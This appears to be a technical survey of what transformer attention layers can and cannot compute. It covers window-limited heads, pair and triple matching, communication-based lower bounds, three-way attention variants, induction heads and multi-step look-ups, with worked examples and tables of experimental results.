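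This combination of heads still cannot recognize balanced brackets nested up to two deep. If a is an opening bracket and b is a closing one, a long run of abab…ab can occur inside an outer pair of brackets or outside all of them, and a short window contains the same letters in both cases. Heads with unlimited windows do not make up for this, because P only indicates that something occurred earlier, not whether the outer bracket is still open.

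Heads with a short window and heads that can attend to all earlier positions cannot replace each other. If every head has a short window, the model's output depends only on a fixed number of letters at the end of the string. For example, five layers with a window of one can reach back five letters, so they cannot determine how a long string begins. A model whose heads can all attend to every earlier position cannot determine how the string ends.

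### Why a longer window can be weaker

A head with a window of two averages over the last two tokens, so it produces the same output after ab as after ba. With no positional encoding, a model with such heads cannot recognize "the last token is a" at every length, even if other heads attend to the whole string. The model gives the same answer for a long string of repeated ab's with or without one more a at the end, since the last two tokens are an a and a b in both cases. Li and Cotterell prove the corresponding result for every window longer than one.

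A window of one can do everything a longer window can, but it may need more layers. For example, a model with a window of four can detect an "a" among the last four letters in one layer. With a window of one, the model has to pass the information along one position at a time, which can take four layers. A shorter window is therefore not always better at a fixed depth.

Positional information can also remove the difference between the two kinds of pattern. If a head has access to each position's index modulo m, and m is at least the length of its window, it can pick out the previous position, the only one in the window whose remainder is one lower (modulo m). Sinusoidal and rotary encodings could supply these remainders if their angles were suitable fractions of a full turn, but the common versions use other angles.

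### Results for mixed heads

Li and Cotterell repeated the length experiments on three designs, each with eight heads per layer. In the first, all heads had a short window; in the second, half did; in the third, every head could see all earlier positions. The table gives the greatest string length up to which the best of 15 runs made no mistakes, for a window of one and no positional encoding. The longest test strings had 500 letters.

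| Condition on the string | Short window only | Half and half | Full view only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ends with a | 500 | 500 | 74 |
| ends with ab | 500 | 500 | 64 |
| starts with a | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| contains the subsequence a…b | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| contains the substring ab | 0 | 500 | 85 |
| consists of repetitions of ab | 0 | 500 | 132 |
| split at the last a | 0 | 114 | 100 |
| balanced brackets, at most two deep | 0 | 126 | 320 |

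The first six rows agree with the theory, and so do the last two, where no design was correct at every length. A longer window often made the mixed models worse. For the substring ab, models with a window of two stayed correct up to 500 letters, but the best model with a window of four made its first mistakes after 73 letters.

Positional encodings did not let an ordinary head find the previous token in these experiments. For the substring ab, the best model with a full view reached 61.9% accuracy without an encoding, 52.6% with the rotary encoding and 51.5% with the sinusoidal one.

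The rotary encoding allowed models with short windows of two and four to recognize how a string ends, but it made the mixed models worse at recognizing how a string begins. The sinusoidal encoding lowered accuracy in most settings.

Models with the rotary encoding and a window of four letters in every head classified all the bracket strings correctly, even those of 500 letters. Five layers with this window can reach back only 20 letters, so the last 20 letters must have been enough to classify every test string. The bracket test is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can follow brackets over long distances.

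Li and Cotterell also trained language models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Replacing half of the heads with heads that have a window of one lowered perplexity by 11.5 to 69.7 points, depending on the positional encoding. This was the best design with all three encodings. The advantage shrank with longer windows and could disappear with the longest.

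Some models with only short windows also did better than models with a full view. This is consistent with the theory, since neither kind of model can do everything the other can. But the theory is about perfect recognition at every length and doesn't predict perplexity. A small training set may also favour heads that have less to learn. Li and Cotterell describe the experiment as a sanity check and warn that larger models or more data could give different results.

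### Reading several adjacent tokens at once

With windows of one, the formula for a substring of k letters nests k operators, so the number of layers grows with the substring. A head that gives different weights to different distances can read several letters at once. Suppose a relative positional encoding, which depends only on the distance between two positions, gives the last three tokens the weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, with the largest weight on the oldest. The head then distinguishes orders that an even average confuses:

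| Last three tokens | Share of a's, equal weights | Share of a's, doubling weights |
|---|---|---|
| a a b | 2/3 | 6/7 |
| a b a | 2/3 | 5/7 |
| b a a | 2/3 | 3/7 |

The weights act like place values in a binary number, so every combination of letters produces a different result. One layer can therefore recognize any fixed substring at its last letter, and a second layer can indicate at the end of the input that the substring occurred. For a substring of k letters, the largest weight is about 2ᵏ times the smallest, so the precision has to grow with k while the depth stays at two layers.

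Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, use this method for substrings that come from the input itself. In a Markov source of order k, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last k tokens. A model that doesn't know these probabilities can estimate them by finding earlier places where the same k tokens occurred and checking how often each token followed. For k = 1, this is the look-up that an induction head performs. Three layers with one head each are enough for every k:

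1. Each position stores the weighted average of the k tokens that end there.
2. Each position also stores the weighted average of the k tokens directly before it.
3. The last position attends to the positions where the second average equals its own first average, and returns the frequencies of the tokens there.

The third step needs a correction, because the dot product of two vectors is not always largest when they are equal. With the weights above and one coordinate for each letter, a b a has the vector (5/7, 2/7) and a a a has the vector (1, 0). The dot product of the first vector with itself is about 0.59, but with the second it is about 0.71, so a search for a b a would give a a a more weight than an exact match. Layer normalization, a standard transformer step that rescales the vector at each position, can give all these vectors length 1. The dot product is then 1 for an exact match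 and about 0.93 for a a a. If the scores are large enough, nearly all the weight goes to exact matches.

The number of layers does not depend on k, but the width grows in proportion to the number of different tokens, and the precision grows with k and the input length T. About log T + k bits per number are enough. The theorem about the operator P covers a different setting, which allows neither positional encodings nor growing precision.

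Without layer normalization and MLPs, the known one-head construction needs about log₂(k + 1) layers, because each layer doubles the number of adjacent tokens each position has information about. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that if the earlier layers attend by position alone, the depth needed for an exact matching head of this kind must grow with the logarithm of k.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduced the three layers to two. The first two steps do not depend on each other, so two heads in the same layer can carry them out. The paper also proves that one head in each of the two layers is enough. A single layer is not. With three different tokens and k = 3, a one-layer model that estimates the frequencies closely enough must satisfy

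2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3

where H is the number of heads, d the width and p the number of bits. If p grows only with the logarithm of T, the heads or the width must grow almost in proportion to the length of the input.

Earlier experiments suggested that a shallow transformer needs about k heads to learn a source of order k. Rajaraman and colleagues trained models with one head per layer for longer. Their two-layer models came close to the best possible predictions for orders up to 4, and their three-layer models did so for orders up to 8, the highest order they tried. Good predictions alone do not show that the models learned the doubling weights used in the construction.

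## Matching pairs and triples of tokens

The letters in the order and substring tests are known before training. In the matching tasks of Sanford and colleagues, each number's partner depends on the number itself. The input is a list of N whole numbers x₁, …, x_N, and the model must answer a question at every position i:

- Pair matching: is there a j such that xᵢ + xⱼ is a multiple of M?
- Triple matching: are there j and k such that xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ is a multiple of M?

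The same position can be used more than once. In the earlier example, 3 4 7 9 with M = 10, the triple test therefore marks the 3 as well as the other numbers, because 3 + 3 + 4 = 10.

### One head for pairs

A single attention head can perform the pair test. The construction places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock with M hours. The query at position i is (cos 2πxᵢ/M, sin 2πxᵢ/M), and the key at position j is (cos 2πxⱼ/M, −sin 2πxⱼ/M). Their dot product is

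cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ)/M)

which equals 1 if the sum is a multiple of M and is smaller otherwise.

The head also needs somewhere to put its weight when there is no match. A blank token at the end of the list always has the score 1 and the value 0, while every number has the value 1. All scores are then multiplied by a large constant. A number without a partner gives nearly all its weight to the blank token, so its output is close to 0. A number with β partners divides its weight evenly among them and the blank token, which gives about β/(β + 1), or at least 1/2. The MLP can easily separate the two cases. For the list 3 4 7 9 and the constant 20, the head produces these outputs:

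| Number | Cosine with 3 | with 4 | with 7 | with 9 | Blank | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.00 |

If a sum misses a multiple of M by one, its cosine is only about 20/M² below 1. Multiplying the cosine by a constant of about M² log N compensates for this small gap, and the number of bits needed grows only with log M. Three coordinates are enough for any N, two for the circle and one for the blank token.

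Training also produces a solution, at least for short lists. In *Beyond Pairwise Attention* (2026), ordinary attention reached 100% test accuracy on lists of six and eight numbers at every width from 16 to 128.

### Picking out arbitrary positions

Three coordinates are enough even for a number with a hundred partners, because all the partners have the same key. Sanford and colleagues use another task, sparse averaging, to measure the width a head needs when the relevant positions have nothing in common. Each token holds a vector and a list of q positions, and the model must return the average of the vectors at those positions.

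In this construction, the key at each of the N positions is a vector of random plus and minus ones, scaled to length 1. If the width is on the order of q log N, then every possible list of q positions has a query whose dot product is 1 with each listed key and between −1/2 and 1/2 with all the others. Multiplying these scores by 25 concentrates the attention on the listed positions. For a list of three positions among 1,000, the other 997 together receive at most about 0.1% of the weight. The head also needs enough coordinates to hold the vector it returns.

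The width cannot be much smaller, because a list that takes one position from each of q neighbouring pairs encodes q bits, and the head receives these bits only through its query. Sanford and colleagues prove that the width times the number of bits per coordinate must be at least proportional to q for the average to be accurate to within 1/(2q). With exact arithmetic, the construction no longer needs the factor log N, but its width is still proportional to q. Their proof that this is nearly the best possible covers only heads whose keys depend on position alone.

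Other networks do worse on this task because their size must grow with N even when q is small. A recurrent network needs at least N/4 bits of memory, since a later token may refer to any of the earlier vectors. A fully connected network needs at least N/2 units in its first layer for each coordinate of the vectors.

### Triples in one layer

In triple matching, the answer at the first position depends on whether two other numbers in the list add up to the required total. The attention head at that position can compare its own number with each of the others, but no term in the sums it computes depends on two of the others at once.

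Sanford and colleagues turn this into a bound using the same kind of communication argument as for a…b…c. Alice and Bob now each have a list of n bits and want to know whether both lists have a 1 in the same place. This takes at least n bits of communication, even if both can send messages.

For n = 3 and M = 10, let the first number in the input be 1. Alice writes 2, 4 or 6 for a 1 in her first, second or third place, and Bob writes 7, 5 or 3. Both write 1 for a 0. (This encoding follows Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025), in *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*. Sanford and colleagues start with a 0 instead, which matches itself if positions may repeat.)

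| Alice's bits | Bob's bits | Input | Match for the first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 2 1 6 1 5 3 | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 2 1 6 1 5 1 | none |

A layer with H heads, d coordinates in each value and p bits per number must therefore satisfy H(d + 1)p ≥ (N − 1)/2, the same inequality as for a…b…c. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) extends the bound to matches among any fixed number of tokens.

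Sanford and colleagues suspect that language rarely requires triple matching in this pure form. A subject, its verb and its object are usually close together, and a model can find one pair first and then add the third word. Two easier versions of the task reflect this. If both partners are within K positions, one layer whose width grows in proportion to K can copy all the tokens in that range, and the MLP can then check them for a match. If each token is a vector and each partner has to cancel a different half of it, the task reduces to two pair tests, which two layers with one head each can perform.

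### Bounds at unlimited precision

The inequality does not rule out a small layer whose numbers have about N bits each. Kozachinskiy and colleagues closed this gap with a measure they call the splitting VC dimension, or split-VC dimension. It adapts the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure from learning theory of how flexible a family of functions is.

Suppose we divide the input positions into two groups and choose m different ways to fill the first. Each way of filling the second group then produces a pattern of m yes-or-no answers, one for each filling of the first. The split-VC dimension is the largest m for which some division and some choice of fillings make all 2ᵐ patterns possible.

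In the example above, let Alice's part be 2 1 1, 1 4 1 or 1 1 6. If Bob's part is 7 1 3, the answers at the first position are yes, no and yes. Bob controls each answer separately by including or omitting the 7, the 5 or the 3, so he can produce all eight patterns. For a list of N numbers, the same method gives a split-VC dimension of about N/2.

A small attention layer cannot produce that many patterns. Bob's part affects the answer only through d + 1 sums in each head, so H heads give H(d + 1) adjustable numbers. The MLP then performs a limited number of arithmetic steps and comparisons. A known theorem bounds the VC dimension of such a family by a polynomial in the number of adjustable numbers and steps, however many digits the numbers have. Kozachinskiy and colleagues conclude that the width, the number of heads or the size of the MLP must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of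 the split-VC dimension.

Unlike the communication bound, this bound applies only when the size of the MLP is limited. It also leaves the power unspecified, so it does not give a length at which a particular model must fail.

The method also strengthens the earlier result for a…b…c. Here the fillings of the first group are the m places where Bob can put his a and c. Each of Alice's letters determines one answer, so the split-VC dimension is at least (n − 1)/2. This means no one-layer transformer of fixed size can detect a…b…c at the end of every input, even with exact arithmetic.

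### The price of equality in bits

One bit of precision can determine whether an attention layer is able to test two strings for equality. In *Every Bit Counts*, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026) consider a layer with one head and one-dimensional values. The input contains two bit strings of equal length, one after the other, and the answer appears at a final token. They prove that the layer can compare strings of 2p − 1 bits using p-bit fixed-point numbers, but not using (p − 1)-bit numbers.

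The impossibility proof is a counting argument. If Alice has y, she needs a different message for every possible string, which takes 2p − 1 bits. But her two sums, at p − 1 bits each, contain only 2p − 2 bits.

The construction uses the numerator to compare the first halves of the strings by subtracting one from the other as binary numbers. It uses the denominator to compare the second halves by flipping every bit of one half and adding it to the other. The result is all 1s if the halves are equal, as in 10 + 01 = 11. The theorem assumes that z is never smaller than y, so that a mismatch always changes the result in a known direction. The input also repeats the leading bits so that no intermediate sum becomes too large.

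Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained one-layer models with two heads and a width of 4, using 32-bit numbers, and then rounded the numbers to fewer bits. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over ten runs, where guessing would give 50. Bold marks the cases in which H(d + 1)p is less than the length of the strings, so that no such layer can be correct on every input:

| Length of each string | 32 bits | 12 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits |
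|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86 | 72 |
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 85 | 65 |
| 50 | 100 | 97 | 99 | 89 | **74** |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | **94** | **71** | **59** |

Accuracy falls as precision drops, but the bound explains only part of the loss. With 4 bits per number, the layer could pass on 40 bits, more than twice the 15 needed for the shortest strings, yet the models still got over a quarter of the answers wrong. Rounding evidently broke solutions that relied on higher precision. Further training with rounded numbers raised this accuracy only to 78%.

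### Triples in deeper models

A second layer makes the equality test much easier. In the first layer, each position in z can retrieve the corresponding bit of y and compare the two. The second layer then only has to check for a mismatch.

Two layers can also handle the inputs that made triple matching hard for one layer. The first number in those inputs is always 1, so attention at every other position can search for a token that brings the pair's sum to M − 1. The first position then checks whether any search succeeded. *InfoFlow* (2026) proves a similar gap between one and two layers for finding the best-matching pair in a list of vectors. Two layers with one head each and six coordinates are enough, while a single layer has difficulty.

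In the full task, however, every position has its own target. A token would have to look for a different partner for each of up to N targets, and nobody has found a way to do this with a few small layers. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that it is impossible, and that the product of width, precision, heads and depth must grow at least as fast as some power of N.

The argument for the conjecture is heuristic. Suppose the numbers are random, except that half of the inputs contain one planted triple. Any two numbers of the triple look random on their own, so they can't be identified as part of a match without the third. If each token can gather information about only a limited number of others, it is unlikely that any position will have information about two members of the triple until that limit reaches about √N. The argument falls short of a proof because a vector could hold a little information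 about every number instead of complete information about a few.

Sanford and colleagues proved bounds that hold at every depth for some related graph tasks. Each token is a vertex that holds a list of its own edges, and the model must decide which vertices lie on a directed cycle of length three or an undirected cycle of length five. The product of width, precision, heads and depth must be at least about N/(log N)², even if attention scores can depend on whether two vertices share an edge.

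The proof does not carry over to triple matching. In the proof, two players simulate the layers by exchanging at least about N bits per layer, which is few compared with the roughly N² bits that describe a graph. A list of N numbers contains only about N log M bits, so the players could send each other the whole list instead of simulating the layers.

The conjecture was still open in 2026, according to *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention*. *Every Bit Counts* describes even two-layer bounds as far beyond current techniques, except for Chen, Peng and Wu's result for models with a causal mask.

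Extra tokens can get around the problem. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) points out that if about N² extra tokens hold the sums of all pairs, one attention layer can check whether any sum has a matching third number.

### Scoring three tokens at once

Another remedy is to change the attention formula. In third-order attention, also called 2-simplicial attention, position i gives a score to every pair of positions j and k:

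sᵢⱼₖ = Σₐ qᵢₐ kⱼₐ k′ₖₐ

The sum runs over the coordinates a, and k and k′ are two different kinds of key. The softmax covers all pairs, and the value of a pair is the product of two value vectors, coordinate by coordinate.

Sanford and colleagues show that one such head performs the triple test. It works like the head for pairs, but with cos(2π(xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ)/M) as the score. The cosine of a sum of three angles expands into four products of three factors each, so four coordinates are enough, plus one for the blank token. But for 1,000 tokens the head computes a billion scores, compared with a million for an ordinary head.

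Kozachinskiy and colleagues designed Strassen attention to reduce this cost. Each token has three vectors f, g and h, and the score contains only products of two vectors at a time:

sᵢⱼₖ = fᵢ · gⱼ + gⱼ · hₖ + hₖ · fᵢ

This is enough for triple matching because the square of a sum of three numbers also contains only products of two: (a + b + c)² = a² + b² + c² + 2ab + 2bc + 2ca. The score can therefore be a large multiple of −(xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ − S)², which is highest when the three numbers add up to S. If the numbers are between 1 and M − 1, the only multiples of M they can add up to are M and 2M, so two heads are enough, one for each value of S. A small extra term breaks ties, so that each head selects a single pair and the MLP can check its sum.

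The exponential of the score is a product of three factors, each of which depends on only two positions. The sums over all pairs then become products of n × n matrices, for which algorithms faster than n³ exist. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-attention*, place these mechanisms in one family and compare their running times for n tokens:

| Attention | Score | Time for exact computation |
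|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | q · k | about n² |
| Third-order | products of three coordinates | about n³ |
| Strassen | f · g + g · h + h · f | about n^2.37 |
| Tree | f · g + g · h, for example | about n² |

Substantially faster exact algorithms would refute standard conjectures in complexity theory. The exponent 2.37 comes from matrix multiplication algorithms that are too complicated for practical use, and in practice the exponent is about 2.81 or 3. Tree attention leaves out any link that would close a loop. It is useful for following chains of look-ups, but it can't support the construction for triples, which needs all three links in a loop.

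All these mechanisms can be approximated in nearly linear time if the entries of their vectors are small enough. However, the limit on the entries is below √(log n), and the Strassen construction for triples exceeds it because it multiplies its vectors by n².

### Experiments with three-way attention

Kozachinskiy and colleagues trained one-layer models with two heads and a width of 128 on triple matching, with 30 to 35 numbers and M = 37. Over eight runs, Strassen attention and third-order attention both reached high accuracy, while ordinary attention did significantly worse. Strassen attention took less time to train than third-order attention.

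The lower bounds do not explain this difference. With 32-bit numbers, the ordinary layer could pass on about 8,000 bits, and the communication bound requires only 17 at this length. Ordinary attention must therefore have had trouble learning the task for some other reason. The test was also easier because the training data usually contained the same numbers as a test list in a different order. About 90% of the 50,000 lists were reorderings of other lists, and the split into training and test data was random.

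*Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) tested models on deciding whether any three different elements of a list add up to a multiple of M. Ordinary attention consistently performed worse than third-order attention, even as the amount of data and the number of layers grew. It also performed worse than triangle multiplication, which keeps a separate vector for every pair of tokens.

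Third-order attention can also help language models, even though their training data do not explicitly require them to match triples. In *Fast and Simplex* (2025), models with third-order attention made better predictions on reasoning, mathematics and coding problems than models of similar size with ordinary attention, and the advantage grew with the number of parameters. *Fast and Simplex* describes its software as far from ready for production.

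In *Linearized 2-Simplicial Attention*, Das, Gupta and Gupta (2026) reduce the computation to about n² by approximating the sum over one of the two partners. They replaced the six ordinary attention layers in a 24-layer model with these new layers and trained both versions on 15 billion tokens. The validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, fell from 2.35 to 2.32. This is a small gain from one run at one model size, and the new layers need more computation per pair of tokens than the ones they replaced.

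## Following a chain of matches

In pair matching, the model only has to report that a number has a partner, but in other tasks it has to use the match to decide what to look for next. For example, to find the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father in a text, a reader first looks up the father's name and then his birthday. A transformer can perform each look-up in such a chain with two layers.

### One look-up in two layers

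In the earlier example, b c a b d a, an induction head at the last a finds the previous a and returns b, the token after it.

The token to match (the earlier a) and the token to return (the b) are at different positions, and the first layer has to bring them together:

1. In layer 1, each position attends to the position directly before it and stores the token it finds there.
2. In layer 2, each position looks for a stored token equal to its own token. It attends to the position with the match and copies the token that stands there.

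For the last position, this gives

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | c | a | **b** | d | a |
| Stored by layer 1 | – | b | c | a | b | d |
| Equal to the last a? | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

If several positions match, a small bonus for later positions directs attention to the most recent one. A start token can receive the attention weight if there is no match.

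According to *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024), one head in each layer is enough, without any MLP. The first head can use only relative position, and the second only content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP, which lacks this positional information, cannot express even one look-up if the alphabet has four or more symbols.

Induction heads are common in trained language models, according to *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, which cites interpretability studies by Elhage and colleagues (2021) and Olsson and colleagues (2022). *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines each layer's role in a small transformer trained on a look-up task. The loss fell suddenly when the two-layer circuit formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The researchers then removed the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output while keeping the second layer's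 attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell by just 0.01 percentage points, so by then the first-layer heads mattered only through the second layer. Earlier in training they had also contributed directly, perhaps as skip-trigrams.

### One layer for the same task

A single layer can perform the look-up only if its size grows with the input. The proof in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* needs just three symbols: 0, 1 and a question mark. As in the argument for a…b…c, Alice has a list of bits and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice writes her bits at the even positions. Bob writes a question mark directly before the bit he wants and a 0 at his other positions, and the string ends with another question mark. If Alice's list is 1 0 1 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the string is

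0 1 0 0 **? 1** 0 1 ?

The induction head's answer at the end of the sequence is the token after the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants. With one layer, the product of the number of heads, the width and the precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length n. With two layers, a constant number of heads and coordinates is enough, with the bits of precision proportional to log n.

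### How the input format can help

One layer does not have this problem with every look-up. Strobl, Angluin and Frank (2025), in *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Do Function Evaluation (Sometimes)*, study a model that reads a table of keys and values, followed by one key, and has to return the value for that key. They compare five ways of writing the table. Suppose the keys 0, 1 and 2 have the values 2, 0 and 1, and the model has to look up key 1:

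| Format | Input | Is one small layer enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Values only, in the order of the keys | 2 0 1, then 1 | yes |
| Key and value in one token, keys in order | (0,2) (1,0) (2,1), then 1 | yes |
| Key and value in one token, keys in any order | (2,1) (0,2) (1,0), then 1 | yes |
| Key and value in separate tokens, keys in order | 0 2 1 0 2 1, then 1 | yes |
| Key and value in separate tokens, keys in any order | 2 1 0 2 1 0, then 1 | no |

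In the first four formats, the position that holds a value also has access to its key, either in the same token or through the positional encoding. The head can place the keys on a circle, as in pair matching, and attend to the position whose key is at the same angle as the key it needs. Four coordinates are enough, two for the key and two for the value.

In the last format, the key is in the neighbouring token and can't be inferred from the position. Strobl and colleagues prove that a one-layer model then needs the product of heads, width and precision to be at least on the order of n log n for n keys, and that this order of growth is enough. Two layers with one head each need only a constant width and about log n bits of precision. In their experiments, small one-layer models learned the first four formats but struggled with the last, where two-layer models did better.

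An induction head has to handle the last format, because the token it matches can occur anywhere and the token it returns is next to the matched token. A single layer fails because it would have to combine two neighbouring tokens before searching.

### Composing two functions

When a task needs two look-ups in a row, a better format no longer saves a small single layer. In function composition, the prompt contains the tables of two functions, g and f, and the model has to return f(g(x)) for a given x. In the Chopin example, g gives a person's father and f gives a person's birthday. Peng and colleagues prove that, if both functions have n possible inputs, one layer cannot always be right when

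H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d the width and p the number of bits.

The proof involves three people. Faye has the table of f, Grace has the table of g, and everyone knows x. Faye and Grace can each send a message to Xavier, who has to give the answer, but they can't communicate with each other. Grace can send g(x). Faye doesn't know g(x), so her message has to cover every possible value, which means describing f completely. There are nⁿ possible functions, so this takes n log₂ n bits.

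In an attention layer, Faye sends her share of the sums in each head, which takes H(d + 1)p bits in total. She has the whole table of f, so it doesn't matter whether a key and its value are in the same token.

A layer that can pass on only half the required bits answers at least one sixth of the questions wrongly, on average over all functions. For eight heads with 64 coordinates each and 32-bit numbers, H(d + 1)p is 16,640, so the theorem applies to functions with more than about 1,600 inputs. Allowing for the extra bits in exact sums raises this threshold to about 2,100. For the same layer, the bound for a…b…c required much longer inputs, of 50,000 letters.

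With two layers, and with each table entry in a single token, the last position can look up g(x) first and f(g(x)) second.

A single layer that scores three tokens at once still needs many heads to follow longer chains. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove in their work on poly-attention that one layer of Strassen attention needs nearly n heads to compute f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). For ordinary attention without an MLP, the alternating-sum argument already showed that k heads in one layer cannot perform k + 1 look-ups.

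### Doubling the chain with each layer

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines k-hop induction, which repeats the induction head's look-up k times. Each look-up starts from the position where the previous one ended and searches only the tokens before it. In b a e b c a b e b d e a, the first look-up starts from the final a, finds the previous a at position 6, and moves to the b after it. The second finds the previous b at position 4 and moves to the c after it, which is the answer for k = 2.

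Performing the look-ups one after another would take k + 1 layers. The construction by Sanford and colleagues needs only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), which is 4 for k = 4 and 11 for k = 1,000. Each layer has one head, and the number of coordinates stays constant.

The saving comes from carrying out look-ups at every position at the same time. The first two layers work like an induction head, but each position also stores the number of the position it has found. In layer 3, each position attends to the position it has stored and copies the number stored there, which is two look-ups away. In layer 4, it does the same with the new number, which leads four look-ups away. For the string d e c d b c a b a, the positions store these numbers:

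| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | d | e | c | d | b | c | a | b | a |
| One look-up (layer 2) | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | – | 6 | 8 |
| Two look-ups (layer 3) | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Four look-ups (layer 4) | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |

In layer 3, position 9 attends to position 8 and copies the 6 stored there. In layer 4, it attends to position 6 and copies the 2 stored there. The token at position 2 is e, which is the answer for k = 4. Position 6 had to complete its own two look-ups before position 9 could use their result.

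Recurrent networks cannot use this shortcut. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network needs either k layers or a width that grows at least in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the length of the string. They prove similar limits for some forms of attention that require less computation, including one that restricts most of the attention to a sliding window. Ordinary transformers can also learn to use the extra depth, as a later section describes.

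The same doubling helps with searching a graph, a set of nodes with arrows between them. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) study depth-first search, in which a model writes down nodes one at a time on the way to a target and backtracks at dead ends. To choose the next node, the model has to look up an arrow that starts at the current node, in a list of up to about N² arrows for N nodes. By the argument for induction heads, the product of heads, width and precision in a single layer must then grow with N². With two layers, a product on the order of N log N is enough for the whole search. It could not be much smaller, because the model has to distinguish 2ᴺ possible sets of visited nodes.

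Additional layers let the model look ahead before it chooses a branch. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check what lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 2 steps for three layers, 3 for four, 5 for five and 9 for six. A longer look-ahead does not guarantee a shorter search on every graph. Ma and Sojoudi prove all their theoretical results in the proof checker Lean.

### A lower bound based on a conjecture

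It seems unlikely that a transformer could follow long chains with far fewer than log k layers, but the proof by Sanford and colleagues depends on a conjecture about massively parallel computation, in which many machines share an input too large for any one of them. In each round of computation, every machine processes the data in its own memory and then exchanges a limited amount of data with the others.

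Such machines can simulate a transformer. One group of machines stores the vector at each position, a second computes the attention score for each pair of positions, and a third collects the weighted values. The simulation takes a number of rounds proportional to the number of layers, so a shallow transformer that solves a task would also give the machines a fast way to solve it.

The conjecture is about a graph that is either one cycle of N nodes or two separate cycles of N/2 nodes each. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so you can't tell them apart from a small part of the graph. According to the conjecture, the machines need on the order of log N rounds to tell which case it is. Walking N/2 steps along the edges would also be enough, because the walk returns to its starting point only if there are two cycles. A chain of look-ups can follow such a walk, so a transformer that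 handled long chains with too few layers would contradict the conjecture.

The result applies when k grows as some power of the input length, no faster than the square root of that length, and the number of heads times the width grows more slowly than k. It describes only how the depth must grow, so it does not rule out, for example, a three-layer model for k = 16.

### An unconditional bound for several layers

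Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit on multi-layer, causally masked transformers that does not depend on a conjecture. They made the look-ups harder by giving each one an extra argument, which the model reads only at the end.

Suppose a prompt contains, in order, a table of mayors by city and year, a table of birthplaces, a person's name, and a year. The model has to identify the mayor of that person's birthplace in that year. Three layers are enough, because the last position can retrieve the name in the first layer, the birthplace in the second and the mayor in the third.

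With two layers, no position has both the birthplace and the year in time to look up the mayor. The position with the name can find the birthplace in the first layer, but the year comes later in the prompt, so it can't pick out the right mayor in the second. It could copy the mayors for every year instead, but there may be too many. The last position has the year but doesn't get the birthplace until the second layer, and it would need the birthplace before then to search for the mayor in that layer.

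The general task is called L-step sequential function composition. It has a starting value z₀, L tables z₁ to z_L, and a query with the arguments w₁ to w_{L−1}. The model has to compute

i₁ = z₁(z₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂), …

and return i_L. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, so the one needed last comes first. The starting value and the query follow at the end.

With L + 1 layers, one head per layer is enough, the width only has to grow as a power of log n, and the precision grows with log n. With L layers, Chen and colleagues prove that the model fails whenever

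Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

For a fixed number of layers, the required size therefore grows as a power of n, which eventually far exceeds any power of log n. This holds no matter which MLPs and positional encodings the model uses.

However, the power is very small. For two layers it is 1/256, and a million raised to this power is about 1.06. The theorem would apply to a two-layer model with eight heads, 64 coordinates and 32-bit numbers only if the prompt reached about 10^1079 tokens. The theorem shows that an additional layer can help in a way that no fixed width can match, but it cannot explain the mistakes of any real model.

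### Players and rounds

The proof divides the prompt among L + 2 players, one for each table, one for the starting value and one for the query. Each layer corresponds to a round of communication. In every round, each player sends everything it has learned to the players before it in the prompt, and they reply. The player's message can be any length, but each reply is limited to 2Hdp bits per token held by the player receiving it, which is enough to send the sums that the attention heads use.

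The earlier players forget the question after they reply. This rule corresponds to the causal mask, which prevents the vectors at earlier positions from depending on later tokens. The tables are also much larger towards the beginning of the prompt. A player with a short input can therefore receive only a small part of an earlier table, and the players with the large tables cannot remember which entries the query needs.

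After each round, Chen and colleagues find a large set of possible contents for the earlier tables that would all have led to the same replies to the later players. The intermediate result can still take many values.

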